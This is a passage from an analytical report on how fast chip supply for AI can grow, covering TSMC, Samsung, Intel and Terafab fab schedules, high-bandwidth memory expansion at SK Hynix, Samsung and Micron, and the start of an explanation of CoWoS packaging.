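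The older fabs in *GATE*'s sample took about 1.7 years from the start of construction to production in South Korea, 1.8 in Taiwan and 2.0 in the United States. Leading-edge fabs take longer, even in Taiwan, where TSMC has the most experience. TSMC launched its two main 2 nm sites, in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, in 2022, according to TrendForce (2025). It began volume production of 2 nm chips three to four years later, in the last quarter of 2025.

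TSMC's C.C. Wei has also given a much longer estimate. He said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process such as A14, the generation after 2 nm, build the capacity and reach high volume. Much of that time is spent on research that starts long before work on the fab. Adding capacity for a process that already works is quicker. 张 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会* that TSMC announced an extra 3 nm fab in Tainan in October 2026, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later. TSMC can probably promise this schedule only because the fab joins an existing site with staff and utilities nearby.

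### What changed between TSMC's Arizona fabs

TSMC's fabs in Phoenix, Arizona, show how the times differ between countries and between a first fab and later ones.

| Fab | Construction began | First machines moved in | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first (4 nm) | 2021 | December 2022 | Late 2024 |
| Arizona, second (3 nm) | 2022 | Late 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| Arizona, third (2 nm and A16) | April 2025 | September 2027 (planned) | By 2030 (planned) |
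| Tainan, new 3 nm phase | – | Early 2027 (planned) | Mid-2027 (planned) |

(A16 is a close relative of the 2 nm process that supplies power from the back of the chip.)

TSMC's first Arizona fab took about two years to go from the arrival of its machines to volume production, partly because skilled workers were scarce. The second should take less than a year, with an experienced workforce already on the site. Lee reported that TSMC expected Arizona's output to grow 1.8-fold in 2026, with yields close to Taiwan's. Taiwan is still faster, as the new phase in Tainan should take only three to six months.

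The second fab, however, will have taken nearly five years from start to finish, compared with less than four for the first. TSMC completed the building in 2025 but didn't start moving in machines until late 2026. In January of that year, Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) still gave a production date of "by 2028". By April, TSMC was aiming for the second half of 2027, and by October for the third quarter of 2027. TSMC has also said that the pace in Arizona depends on the market. The five years therefore partly reflect how urgently TSMC wanted the fab, so they don't show how fast it could have built it.

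TSMC plans to move the first machines into its third Arizona fab about 29 months after groundbreaking, based on the move-in date in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). If production follows about ten months later, as planned for the second fab, it could begin in mid-2028. TSMC promises production only by the end of the decade, which leaves time for problems with a newer process or a drop in demand.

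### How quickly TSMC's total capacity is growing

TSMC plans to expand 2 nm and A16 capacity by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. This rate is weak evidence of an acceleration, since a new process nearly always grows fast because it starts from almost nothing. In the second quarter of 2026, 2 nm chips brought in only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue.

Growth should already be slower by 2028. In October, Wei said that yearly 2 nm capacity would more than double in 2027. Growth averaging 70% a year over 2027 and 2028 is a 2.9-fold increase, so if capacity doubles in 2027, it can grow only about 45% in 2028.

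TSMC has told its suppliers that it plans to raise 2 nm capacity from 90,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026 to 110,000 in mid-2027, according to Taiwanese press reports summarized in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026). Under the same plan, 3 nm capacity would rise from 120,000–130,000 wafers per month at the end of 2025 to 180,000 at the end of 2026 and 210,000 in mid-2027.

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but demand for 3 nm has led it to plan new 3 nm fabs in Tainan, Arizona and Japan. None of them will produce anything before 2027, so the extra 50,000–60,000 wafers per month in 2026 had to come from buildings TSMC already had. It converted some 5 nm machines to 3 nm and got more wafers out of its existing lines.

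Converting 5 nm lines to 3 nm takes capacity away from 5 nm, so growth in 3 nm capacity overstates growth in the total. The total number of wafers may even fall, because 3 nm wafers need more EUV passes. The machines that support 10,000 wafers at 5 nm can support only about 7,000 at 3 nm.

Counting all three generations together gives a fairer measure of growth. In the table, the 5 nm figure for 2025 comes from Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, and the 3 nm figure for 2027 adds the 50,000 wafers per month that Global Semi Research expected for that year. The 2 nm figures for 2025 and 2027 and the later 5 nm figures are assumptions.

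| Thousand wafers per month | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 20 | 90 | 140 |
| 3 nm | 125 | 180 | 230 |
| 5 nm generation | 120 | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 265 | 370 | 460 |
| Growth of total | – | 40% | 24% |

The 40% for 2026 is probably too high. At 20 EUV passes per wafer and the speed Patel assumed, a phase that makes 25,000 wafers per month needs about ten EUV machines. That growth would have taken about 45 machines, but only about half of the 65 that ASML planned to ship in 2026 were likely to go to logic makers. TSMC may have made up some of the difference with machines it had received earlier or wasn't fully using. The 2027 figure fits the expected supply better, because it would take about 38 machines and logic makers should get about 43.

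Growth of 20–30% a year therefore looks realistic for TSMC's advanced capacity in 2027 and 2028. That is well above the 15% Dean assumed but far below the 85% required by the compounding view. If computing per wafer improves 1.35× a year and AI's share stays the same, 25% wafer growth means AI computing output grows about 1.7× a year.

TSMC has a lot under construction for the years after 2028. 张 quotes two totals from the October call, nearly 25 projects in the article's summary and nearly 20 fabs in its transcript. The lower total matches Wei's breakdown of 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six more abroad. Some of these are packaging plants, which add no logic wafers.

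### Samsung and Intel

Samsung's foundry, which makes chips for other companies, adopted the newest type of transistor in 2022, before TSMC. But it struggled with low yields, and most large customers stayed with TSMC.

Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, shows that a lack of customers can delay a fab as much as construction can. Samsung announced the fab in 2021 and aimed to start production in 2024, then pushed the date back to 2026. In July 2025, Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of Samsung's chips up to 2033, and Elon Musk said the Taylor fab would make Tesla's next-generation AI chips. The deal gave Samsung a much better reason to equip the fab.

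Samsung's memory business is making so much money that the company can now afford to expand its foundry. But the foundry has to compete with the memory business for scarce EUV machines, which DRAM also needs. In July, Wei spoke enviously of a memory maker's 86% gross margin. While memory is that profitable, Samsung has little reason to give a machine to a foundry that has been losing money.

Intel makes its own processors on 18A, a process roughly comparable to TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm, at an Arizona fab designed for about 40,000 wafers per month. In October 2025, its finance chief said the yield was high enough to supply products but not yet high enough for the profit margins Intel wanted. By July 2026, a headline on TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) described 18A as "finally running smoothly". Neither Intel nor Samsung publishes its yields, so outsiders can't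 easily compare them with TSMC's.

Intel's next process, 14A, matters more for the 2030s. Intel warned in July 2025 that it might stop developing 14A if it couldn't find a significant outside customer. Tesla has since become the first large one, according to *TSMC és Elon Musk közös félvezetőgyárat tervez* (2026), an article on the small Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu. In 2025, Intel was aiming to start trial production of 14A in 2027. Intel also has a head start with high-NA machines, which TSMC plans to adopt only in 2030.

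TSMC's chief executive, Wei, said in July that a chip designer needs about five years to switch manufacturers, including the time to learn the new process, make test chips and wait for capacity. He benefits if customers believe this, but designers do have to adapt a chip to each process. On his timetable, a company that turned to Intel or Samsung during the shortage of 2026 would get large volumes around 2031. These rivals can therefore do little about the present shortage, but could matter a good deal in the 2030s.

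### Terafab

Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla want to build a chip complex, Terafab, in Grimes County, Texas. It would supply SpaceX's satellites and the data centers Musk wants to put in space. The first phase could cost $55 billion, and all four phases $119 billion, according to *School districts approve $1.66 billion in tax breaks for SpaceX chipmaking plant* (Leinfelder, 2026). The governor's office later put the first phase at more than $16.8 billion.

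The Texas Comptroller, the state's finance office, lists phase 2 of Terafab for construction between 2029 and 2031, and a separate filing from the office puts phase 4 in 2035 and 2036. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Terafab has already begun ordering machines from ASML and others, but SpaceX has told US regulators that it and Tesla still have to negotiate specific projects, timelines and spending.

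A leading-edge 2 nm fab costs $25–35 billion to build and equip, according to TechSpot, so Terafab's $119 billion would pay for three to five. Four fabs making 25,000 wafers a month each would add 100,000 a month, about as much as TSMC may have added in 2026 alone. At Patel's figure of about 55,000 3 nm wafers per gigawatt, that is enough for about 22 gigawatts of AI chips a year, less than a quarter of the 100 gigawatts Musk wants. The real figure would be lower because part of the money is meant for memory, packaging and testing.

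A greater difficulty is that neither SpaceX nor Tesla has ever run a leading-edge fab. Intel joined the project in April 2026 to contribute its expertise, and in October Musk and Wei confirmed that Terafab was also talking to TSMC. According to HardverFokusz.hu, Terafab has offered TSMC financing, a stake and fixed purchases.

Musk said that his companies would build and operate Terafab and that TSMC might sublease part of it, but Wei insisted that "the fab has to be run by TSMC" (Zhang, 2026, *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk's Terafab*). Both could get what they want if TSMC rented a finished building and ran it with its own staff. Terafab would then supply the cleanroom space that TSMC was short of in 2026, and world output would rise sooner than if Musk's companies had to learn chipmaking from the start.

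### Whether rivals add to supply

Adding chipmakers doesn't necessarily increase chip output, because they compete for the same EUV machines. If ASML ships 110 EUV machines in 2028 and half go to logic makers, those can equip five or six fab phases of 25,000 wafers per month each. TSMC alone could use nearly all of those machines, so each one that goes to Terafab or Samsung is one TSMC doesn't get, and it may produce fewer working chips there. If a rival's yield is 50% and TSMC's is 75%, moving a machine from TSMC to the rival cuts the number of working chips it helps make by a third.

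Experienced engineers are scarce too, especially around new American fabs. TSMC's proposed Texas site is in the county next to Terafab's, and both projects are expected to be in heavy construction or machine installation around 2030, so they would compete for many of the same people.

Rivals could still increase the total in two ways. As long as cleanrooms are scarcer than machines, any company that finishes a suitable building can put machines to work sooner. Over a longer period, extra orders give ASML and its suppliers a reason to expand. TSMC deliberately plans for less than its customers ask for because Wei thinks their combined forecasts exceed what they can use. If he is too cautious, orders from Samsung, Intel and Terafab could lead ASML to build machines that TSMC alone would not have ordered.

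TSMC's rivals will probably add little capacity before 2030 and more afterward, when ASML has had time to respond. They would add the most if their yields came close to TSMC's.

### Fabs that could open after 2030

A fab that opens in 2029 or 2030 will probably still be adding capacity in 2031, so the current construction sites give some indication of capacity in the early 2030s. For the fourth and fifth Arizona fabs, the table uses the third fab's planned 29 months to the first machines, plus ten months to start production.

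| Site | Position in December 2026 | Possible start of production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taichung (A14) | Under construction | 2028, with room for later phases |
| TSMC, third Arizona fab | Under construction | 2028–2030 |
| TSMC, fourth Arizona fab | Early construction since April | Mid-2029 or later |
| TSMC, fifth Arizona fab | Ground broken on December 4 | Early 2030 or later |
| TSMC, sixth Arizona fab onward | Planned without dates | After mid-2030 |
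| TSMC, Brazos County, Texas | Under evaluation | 2031 |
| Intel, first Ohio fab | Intel's plan from 2025 | 2030 or 2031 |
| Terafab, phase 2 | Tax incentives under way | 2031 or 2032 |

TSMC's Texas project has the most precise schedule of its plans for the 2030s, but is one of the least certain. The company has applied for tax breaks on a $22.6 billion fab. Most of the $14 billion equipment budget would be spent in 2030, and production would start in 2031 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). The state comptroller has recommended the application, and a local school district will hold a hearing on December 10 (KXXV, 2026, *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive*). TSMC told Taiwanese media that it had not made a final decision.

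TSMC plans six logic fabs and two packaging plants in Arizona, and in July 2026 it announced at least four more plants of both kinds. The total is now at least 12, perhaps ten of them logic fabs. The construction schedule for the first six fabs runs past 2030, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).

TSMC started building its third, fourth and fifth Arizona fabs within 20 months. If it starts one a year from now on, the sixth to the tenth will begin production between about 2031 and 2035. If TSMC's total capacity grows 25% in 2028, 20% in 2029 and 17% in 2030, roughly in line with the supply of EUV machines, it will reach about 800,000 wafers per month. Another Arizona fab making 25,000 wafers per month would add about 3% to that total.

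The next table shows how many phases of that size TSMC would have to finish each year to keep growing from there.

| Growth in wafer capacity | Phases finished in 2031 | Phases finished in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 3 | 5 |
| 15% a year | 5 | 8 |
| 25% a year | 8 | 20 |

Growth of 10–15% a year looks feasible, since TSMC will need to build about four phases a year to meet its plans for 2026 and 2027. To keep growing 25% a year, it would have to build about five times as fast by 2035. It would also have to approve the fabs for 2035 by about 2031, probably before it knew how well the fabs approved in 2026 and 2027 had paid off.

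### Land, power, water and workers

Land should not limit TSMC's expansion in the United States. Its second plot in Phoenix has room for at least five more fabs, according to Electronics360. The Texas site covers more than 3,200 acres (謝, 2026, *台積電向德州遞租稅優惠申請 擬投資7100億設新晶圓廠*), compared with about 1,100 for the original Arizona campus.

TSMC can manage the water needs of its fabs in Phoenix, which is in a desert, if it plans ahead. It is building a treatment plant there that should allow it to recycle at least 90% of its water from 2028. Each further group of fabs will need a similar plant, which will add more to the cost than to the construction time if TSMC builds the plant and the fabs together.

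Power is a bigger worry in Taiwan. When an analyst asked in January 2026 whether electricity would hold back AI, TSMC's management said its first concern was Taiwan's own supply, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC can't easily move this growth elsewhere because it builds fastest in Taiwan and plans to keep most of its capacity there.

Workers look like the hardest of the four to find quickly. TSMC expects its first three Arizona fabs to employ about 6,000 people, or 2,000 each. It had just over 3,500 employees in the state in 2026, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. At that rate of 2,000 per fab, ten fabs would need about 20,000 people, nearly six times the 2026 workforce. Reaching that number in nine years would require growth of about 21% a year, just within the 26% limit in the earlier example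 of training newcomers. TSMC can also send engineers from Taiwan, as it did for the first fab.

Finishing 20 phases in one year would be harder, because TSMC would have to hire and train 40,000 people that year, at 2,000 per phase, and find the construction crews. The Arizona project has already involved about 30,000 construction workers, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on $265B Arizona Expansion* (2026). Automation could reduce these numbers, but it would probably have to reduce them a lot to allow growth of 25% a year until 2035.

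### Dependence on Taiwan

All these projections assume that TSMC's fabs in Taiwan keep running. An earthquake, a long power failure or a Chinese blockade could stop many of them at once. Once TSMC finishes all the Arizona fabs it has announced, they will have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond, according to the City of Phoenix. Nearly all the rest will presumably be in Taiwan. If TSMC still makes 90% of the world's advanced logic chips by then, Taiwan will make more than 60% of them, and its share will be higher until then. Losing the Taiwanese fabs would reduce supply far more than any of the slowdowns considered so far. If TSMC had 560,000 wafers per month of capacity in Taiwan in 2030 (70% of 800,000), replacing it would take more than 200 EUV machines, or about two years of ASML's entire output at the rate it is considering for 2028. Chipmakers would also need fab space before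 they could install the machines.

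## How fast memory makers can add high-bandwidth memory

New logic fabs can increase accelerator output only if there is enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with the chips. HBM was already the scarcest input in the second half of 2025. Memory makers have since announced very large expansions, but much of the new capacity won't start production before 2030.

### How an HBM stack is made

To connect the DRAM chips in an HBM stack, the memory maker etches thousands of tiny holes through the DRAM wafers and fills them with copper. It then grinds the wafers very thin, cuts them into chips and bonds 8, 12 or 16 chips on top of each other. The base die at the bottom of the stack passes data between the memory and the accelerator. For HBM4, the generation used with Nvidia's Rubin, SK Hynix gets its base dies from TSMC, while Samsung makes them in its own foundry.

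HBM takes much more wafer area than the same amount of ordinary DRAM. Its vertical connections and very wide interface use space that could have held memory. Stacking also wastes good chips, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer bonds successfully 98% of the time, about 85% of 8-layer stacks, 78% of 12-layer stacks and 72% of 16-layer stacks will work.

SK Hynix said in 2024 that HBM needs at least twice the production capacity of ordinary DRAM, according to TechPowerUp. Borecraft's *Korea’s HBM bet is widening the squeeze into DDR4 and back-end test* puts the ratio at roughly three compared with DDR5, the standard memory for PCs and servers. For example, HBM would use three times as many wafers per bit if it needed 1.8 times the area per bit and the share surviving testing and stacking were 60% of DDR5's. Memory makers don't publish their area and survival figures,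 so the exact ratio is uncertain.

### What 100,000 wafers a month give and take

A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds very roughly 3 terabytes (TB) of usable memory. At a ratio of three, the same wafer gives about 1 TB of HBM. Suppose memory makers move 100,000 wafers per month, or 1.2 million a year, from one to the other:

| | As ordinary DRAM | As HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per year | 3.6 million TB | 1.2 million TB |
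| Enough for | 225 million PCs with 16 GB each, or 300 million phones with 12 GB each | 4.2 million Rubin accelerators with 288 GB each |

That is about 8% of Samsung and SK Hynix's combined capacity, but it would remove enough memory to supply most of the PCs sold in a normal year.

A Rubin rack has about 54 TB of ordinary low-power DRAM for its processors, in addition to about 21 TB of HBM across its 72 accelerators. By the same round figures, the ordinary DRAM takes 18 wafers and the HBM takes 21. Ordinary DRAM for all 4.2 million accelerators would therefore use another 87,000 wafers per month, so phones and PCs would lose nearly twice as many wafers as they would to HBM alone.

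At Patel's estimate of 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, the two together would supply about 13 gigawatts of AI chips a year, nearly half of what the world was adding in 2026. Moving wafers to HBM can therefore increase its supply a lot and quickly, but it has already raised prices for PC buyers. Notebookcheck reported that a 32 GB memory kit had gone from about $100 to $600.

### SK Hynix

SK Hynix had 58% of the HBM market by revenue in early 2026, with Samsung and Micron at 21% each, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). SK Hynix can make about 550,000 DRAM wafers per month, 200,000 of them in Wuxi, China. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity to 1M Monthly Wafers* (2026), which relays Korean press reports, describes a plan to raise this to about a million by 2030 or 2031.

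The first part of SK Hynix's increase comes from M15X, a fab in Cheongju, which should reach about 80,000 wafers per month in 2027. Most of the rest comes from Y1, the first of four large fabs in Yongin, south of Seoul. TrendForce reported that the company has moved the opening of the first of Y1's six cleanrooms from May to February 2027. It should start installing machines in the second quarter, according to SemiWiki (2026), and the whole fab should add 360,000 wafers per month by the first half of 2030.

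The second fab, Y2, should add most of its capacity in the 2030s. SK Hynix plans to break ground in July 2027, open the first cleanroom in June 2029 and keep spending on the site until October 2031, according to 快科技's *SK海力士砸54万亿韩元新建两座晶圆厂* (2026). Y1 should take a little over three years to fill after its first cleanroom opens, and at the same pace Y2 would be full in the second half of 2032.

SK Hynix also wants to finish building the fourth Yongin fab by 2033, 12 years earlier than it first planned. If all four fabs are the same size and it fills one every two years, it will add 180,000 wafers per month of capacity each year. Capacity would grow by about 18% in 2031, with growth falling to about 11% by 2035 as the total gets larger. These figures don't subtract any old lines that close.

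The Yongin fabs are part of SK Hynix's plan to invest 1,100 trillion won, or about $710 billion (Wang 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). Of that, 600 trillion won is for Yongin, 100 trillion for Cheongju and 400 trillion for a new site in the southwest of the country (Song 2026, *SK hynix to Invest 1,100 Trillion Won*). The total is a long-term plan rather than a budget. SK Hynix expected to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026 (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*), and at 40 trillion a year the full investment would take more than 27 years.

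Equipment spending will be a better guide to what SK Hynix delivers. The 31 trillion won it has committed to Y1 pays for the frame of the fab, and Asia Business Daily puts the remaining cost at about 130 trillion. To fill Y1 by mid-2030, SK Hynix would have to spend around 40 trillion won a year on it, as much as the company's entire capacity budget for 2026. It can afford to, since its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 83.3 trillion won and it plans to return 100 trillion to shareholders.

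SK hynix puts up buildings on a fixed schedule, then adds cleanrooms and machines as customers ask for them (李, *380亿美元！SK海力士新建两座存储芯片工厂，产能将按客户需求逐步扩大*). If demand weakens, it could leave some of the Y1 plant's cleanrooms unfinished or empty.

SK Hynix is also adding plants that stack and test HBM. One in Cheongju, P&T7, should have all its lines running by 2028, according to Wccftech's *SK Hynix Answers the HBM Shortage With a 32-Soccer-Field Mega-Fab* (2026). Another, in Indiana, should open its cleanroom in the second half of 2028 and start volume production in the third quarter of 2029. It will eventually handle hundreds of thousands of wafers a year. Neither plant will make DRAM, so they will raise HBM output only if the fabs send them more wafers.

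### Samsung and Micron

Samsung is the largest DRAM maker, with capacity in the mid-600,000s of wafers per month, according to an October 2025 report by TrendForce. Samsung is equipping its P4 fab in Pyeongtaek sooner than planned and may start ordering machines for the next fab, P5, in the second quarter of 2027.

Samsung's P5 will be two identical fabs, so Samsung hopes customers won't have to test and approve chips from the second one separately. The first should start mass production in late 2028, and the two should eventually make about 600,000 wafers per month, according to Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*. That total includes flash memory and logic chips as well as DRAM, and Samsung can shift production between them. If half the wafers went to DRAM, P5 would raise Samsung's DRAM capacity by almost 50%, mostly after 2029.

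Micron has less capacity than either Korean firm. It expects its first new fab in Idaho to start producing wafers around mid-2027. As of December 2025, it planned to have a second Idaho fab running by the end of 2028 and to get its first output from New York in 2030 or later. According to Borecraft, it is converting a fab in Taiwan to packaging instead of adding DRAM capacity there.

The table shows the expected dates for the main DRAM projects. A cleanroom date is when the maker can start installing machines, and useful output comes months later.

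| Project | Planned dates | DRAM wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, M15X | Growing through 2027 | 80,000 |
| Micron, first Idaho fab | First wafers mid-2027 | – |
| SK Hynix, Y1 | First cleanroom February 2027, full by mid-2030 | 360,000 |
| Samsung, P5 pair | First line late 2028, second later | Part of 600,000 |
| SK Hynix, Y2 | First cleanroom June 2029 | – |
| Micron, New York | 2030 or later | – |
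| SK Hynix, fourth Yongin fab | Building finished by 2033 | – |
| Samsung and SK Hynix, southwest Korea | Mid-2030s | – |

The southwestern project is the largest and most distant. Samsung and SK Hynix said they would together invest 800 trillion won there (Kim, 2026, *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants*). SK Hynix still had to agree on a location with the government.

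### Where the "one-sixth" estimate comes from

In July 2026, several news sites reported an estimate that SK Hynix would have only one-sixth of its planned new capacity by 2028. They credited it to Bank of America, but it seems to have come from the memory industry. Saleem (2026), in *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity*, and Deep News' *Bank of America* both name the bank at first but later attribute the estimate to people in the industry. 东方财富网's *产能扩张只是“画饼” SK海力士2028年承诺或仅能完成六分之一* (2026) cites only an unnamed source in Taiwan's memory supply chain. None of the three articles gives a calculation or explains which plan the source meant.

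The one-sixth estimate may not describe a delay. If it refers to Y1, it means a single cleanroom, or about 60,000 wafers per month. If it refers to the planned increase from 550,000 to a million wafers per month, it means about 75,000, roughly what M15X should add on its own. Y1 won't get its first machines until the spring of 2027, so one full cleanroom in 2028 would be close to the published schedule. The source could have meant something worse, but the remark is weak evidence because it was anonymous and included no calculation.

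Bank of America expects South Korea's working capacity to grow by less than 10% a year, after subtracting old plants that close and wafers that fabs lose when they switch to newer processes. Four years of such growth would add at most 46%. President Lee Jae-myung wants to double the country's memory capacity by 2030, which would require growth of about 19% a year.

SK Hynix's target looks optimistic for the same reason. Adding 80,000 wafers from M15X and 360,000 from Y1 to its present 550,000 gives 990,000, but only if the company closes no old lines. If its capacity grew just under 10% a year, it would reach about 800,000 by mid-2030. Actual capacity will probably fall between these two figures, since SK Hynix is expanding faster than the country as a whole.

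Its recent record suggests that small shortfalls are more likely than a collapse. In October 2025, Korean press reports projected that its capacity would reach about 620,000 wafers per month by the end of 2026. The figures from June 2026 imply about 590,000.

Wafer counts also overstate the problem. A newer process has more steps, so the same cleanroom makes fewer wafers, but each wafer holds more memory. Switching an old line to a newer process therefore usually increases memory output, while closing the line reduces it somewhat.

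For the southwestern site, the Taiwanese source expected the basic infrastructure to take about five years, and the cleanrooms and machines another three to four. This is one person's judgment, but it seems reasonable for a site without existing power and water connections. That schedule would put the first output around 2035.

### How long the shortage may last

SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, said in August 2026 that he expected the shortage to last until the end of 2030, and the company gave a similar forecast in October. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites industry forecasts of shortages through at least 2027. Kwak has an interest in predicting a long shortage, because worried customers sign long contracts. But long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK Hynix's production capacity for 2027 and 2028, so a shortage through 2028 is much better supported than one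 through 2030.

A rough comparison of supply and demand also suggests that the memory shortage will ease slowly. 东方财富网 cites an industry estimate that advanced memory would meet only about 60% of AI-related demand in 2026. The research firm Omdia expects demand for DRAM and flash to grow 19% a year from 2025 to 2030. If the number of DRAM wafers grows 11% a year and the memory on each wafer grows 7% a year, supply would also grow 19% a year, and the gap would not narrow.

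Demand is less certain than supply. SK Hynix forecasts that investment in AI data centers will rise about sevenfold between 2025 and 2030, or nearly 50% a year, but its shares had lost half their value by October because investors feared AI spending would slow. If spending does slow, the shortage could end well before Y1 is fully equipped. Otherwise, the shortage is most likely to ease between 2029 and 2031, as memory makers install machines in Y1, P5 and Micron's new fabs.

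The shortage might also be partly deliberate. A class-action lawsuit filed in California in June 2026 accuses Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of using the move to HBM as a pretext for cutting production of older memory and raising prices. The accusation is unproven, and even if it were true, the makers could not quickly produce much more without new cleanrooms.

### How fast HBM output can grow in the early 2030s

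The yearly output of HBM, measured in bits, is:

HBM output = DRAM wafers × share made into HBM × memory per wafer at full yield × yield

Stack height isn't in this equation because taller stacks put more memory beside each accelerator without getting more memory out of a wafer. They also usually lower the yield. Korean chip analyst Park Seong-mun made this point about reports that Nvidia might use shorter stacks for Rubin. Park saw the shorter stacks as a way to get enough HBM rather than a sign of weak demand, according to 吳 (2026) in *半導體投資估2028年登頂 SK海力士下半年受矚目*.

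If each layer bonds successfully 98% of the time, as in the earlier example, going from 12 layers to 8 gives about 63% more working stacks from the same number of DRAM chips. Each stack holds a third less memory, so the total rises by only about 8%, and that gain can't be repeated. Nvidia could ship many more accelerators if customers accepted less memory on each.

Better yield can raise output for a while. Going from 60% to 75% over five years would add about 4.5% a year. But with each new HBM generation, makers have to relearn much of how to improve yield, so the average gain over a decade is probably smaller.

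Denser DRAM is a steadier source of growth, though HBM doesn't get the full benefit. HBM4 has twice as many data connections as the previous generation, HBM3E, and these take up some of the area that the newer process saves.

The table combines these effects for a typical year between 2031 and 2035. The rates are judgments, not forecasts by the memory makers. The middle case for wafers is slightly above Bank of America's estimate for South Korea, because it includes new fabs elsewhere and assumes that Y2 and P5 get their machines.

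| Source of yearly growth | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| More DRAM wafers | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Denser DRAM | 4% | 7% | 10% |
| Better yield | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Growth with a constant HBM share | 11% | 20% | 31% |
| Larger share of wafers made into HBM | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Total growth in HBM | 11% | 26% | 47% |

The high case can't last long. If HBM took 35% of DRAM wafers in 2030, its share would have to pass 60% by 2035, compared with about 45% in the middle case.

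HBM output should grow faster before 2030, while memory makers are still moving wafers to HBM. If HBM's share of wafers rose from 20% in 2026 to 35% in 2030, that alone would increase HBM output by 15% a year. If total wafer output also grew 12% a year and density 7%, HBM output would grow about 38% a year. In 2024, SK Hynix expected growth of more than 60%, but at that time makers could take wafers from a much larger pool of ordinary DRAM.

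Accelerator output, measured in H100e, can grow faster than HBM output because newer chips do more computing per gigabyte of memory. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 has 80 GB of memory, and Rubin has 288 GB for almost nine times as much 8-bit computing, or about 33 GB per H100e. Computing per gigabyte therefore grew about 1.25× a year between late 2022 and late 2026.

If that continues, the HBM supply in the middle case could support growth in computing output of about 1.6× a year in the early 2030s, with a range of 1.4× to 1.8×. That is close to what TSMC's fabs and the supply of EUV machines seem to allow. Memory therefore probably won't be a much tighter limit than logic, but its growth doesn't support the compounding view either.

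The ratio of computing speed to memory doesn't rise steadily. It fell with some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which gained proportionally more memory than 8-bit speed, then jumped with Rubin. AI agents that work for hours have to keep a lot of information in memory, so if they become the main use of accelerators, designers may prefer to add memory, and output in H100e would grow more slowly.

### Chinese memory makers

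The three main firms make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, according to CSIS. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, could add to that supply. But US export controls keep it from buying EUV machines and much other advanced equipment, so it will probably struggle to match its rivals' density and yield. US controls also stop the three main firms from selling advanced HBM to China, so any HBM that CXMT makes will probably go mostly to Chinese accelerators such as Huawei's.

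Little solid evidence exists on how much HBM CXMT can make, and even less on its plans after 2030. Its ordinary DRAM may matter more to the rest of the world than its HBM. If a CXMT wafer holds two-thirds as much memory as a Korean one, an extra 150,000 CXMT wafers per month for phones and PCs would let Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron move 100,000 of theirs to HBM without worsening the shortage of ordinary memory. This would work only if phone and PC makers could use Chinese memory, which American and allied governments may discourage.

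Tighter US rules on equipment could also reduce supply by preventing SK Hynix from modernizing its DRAM capacity in Wuxi, China, which is more than a third of the company's total.

### Designs that need less HBM

AI companies can already use less HBM per task. Storing a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the space they need, sometimes with little loss of quality. An AI system can also move the data it stores for a long conversation, known as the KV cache, to slower memory until the data is needed again. SK Hynix is building a flash memory fab, M17, in Cheongju partly to meet the demand it expects for this kind of storage. These savings tend to encourage larger models and longer conversations, so they may not reduce total demand for HBM.

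Other designs replace HBM. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a wafer and keeps data in memory built into the chip, which is much faster than DRAM. According to 吳, Cerebras has begun working with AMD, Microsoft and Amazon.

But this kind of memory takes up a lot of space. Cerebras's third-generation chip takes up an entire TSMC 5 nm wafer and holds 44 GB, whereas a DRAM wafer provides about 1,000 GB of HBM, so matching one DRAM wafer would take about 23 TSMC wafers. The design suits customers who will pay for very fast answers, but using it on a large scale would replace a shortage of memory with a worse shortage of leading-edge logic.

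## How fast advanced packaging can be expanded

For much of 2023 to 2025, packaging was the slowest step in making an accelerator. TSMC has since expanded its packaging lines much faster than its fabs.

### How CoWoS works

The name, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, describes the order of the work:

1. TSMC makes a wafer of interposers, the thin layers of wiring that will connect the chips. Vertical copper connections run down into each one.
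2. Machines place tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the wafer and join them to it through thousands of tiny solder bumps.
3. Resin fills the gaps around the chips and holds them in place. TSMC then grinds the back of the wafer until the vertical connections reach the surface.
4. Saws cut the wafer into pieces, each with a full set of chips.
5. TSMC or an outside firm solders each piece to a substrate, a small and very dense circuit board, and tests the finished package.

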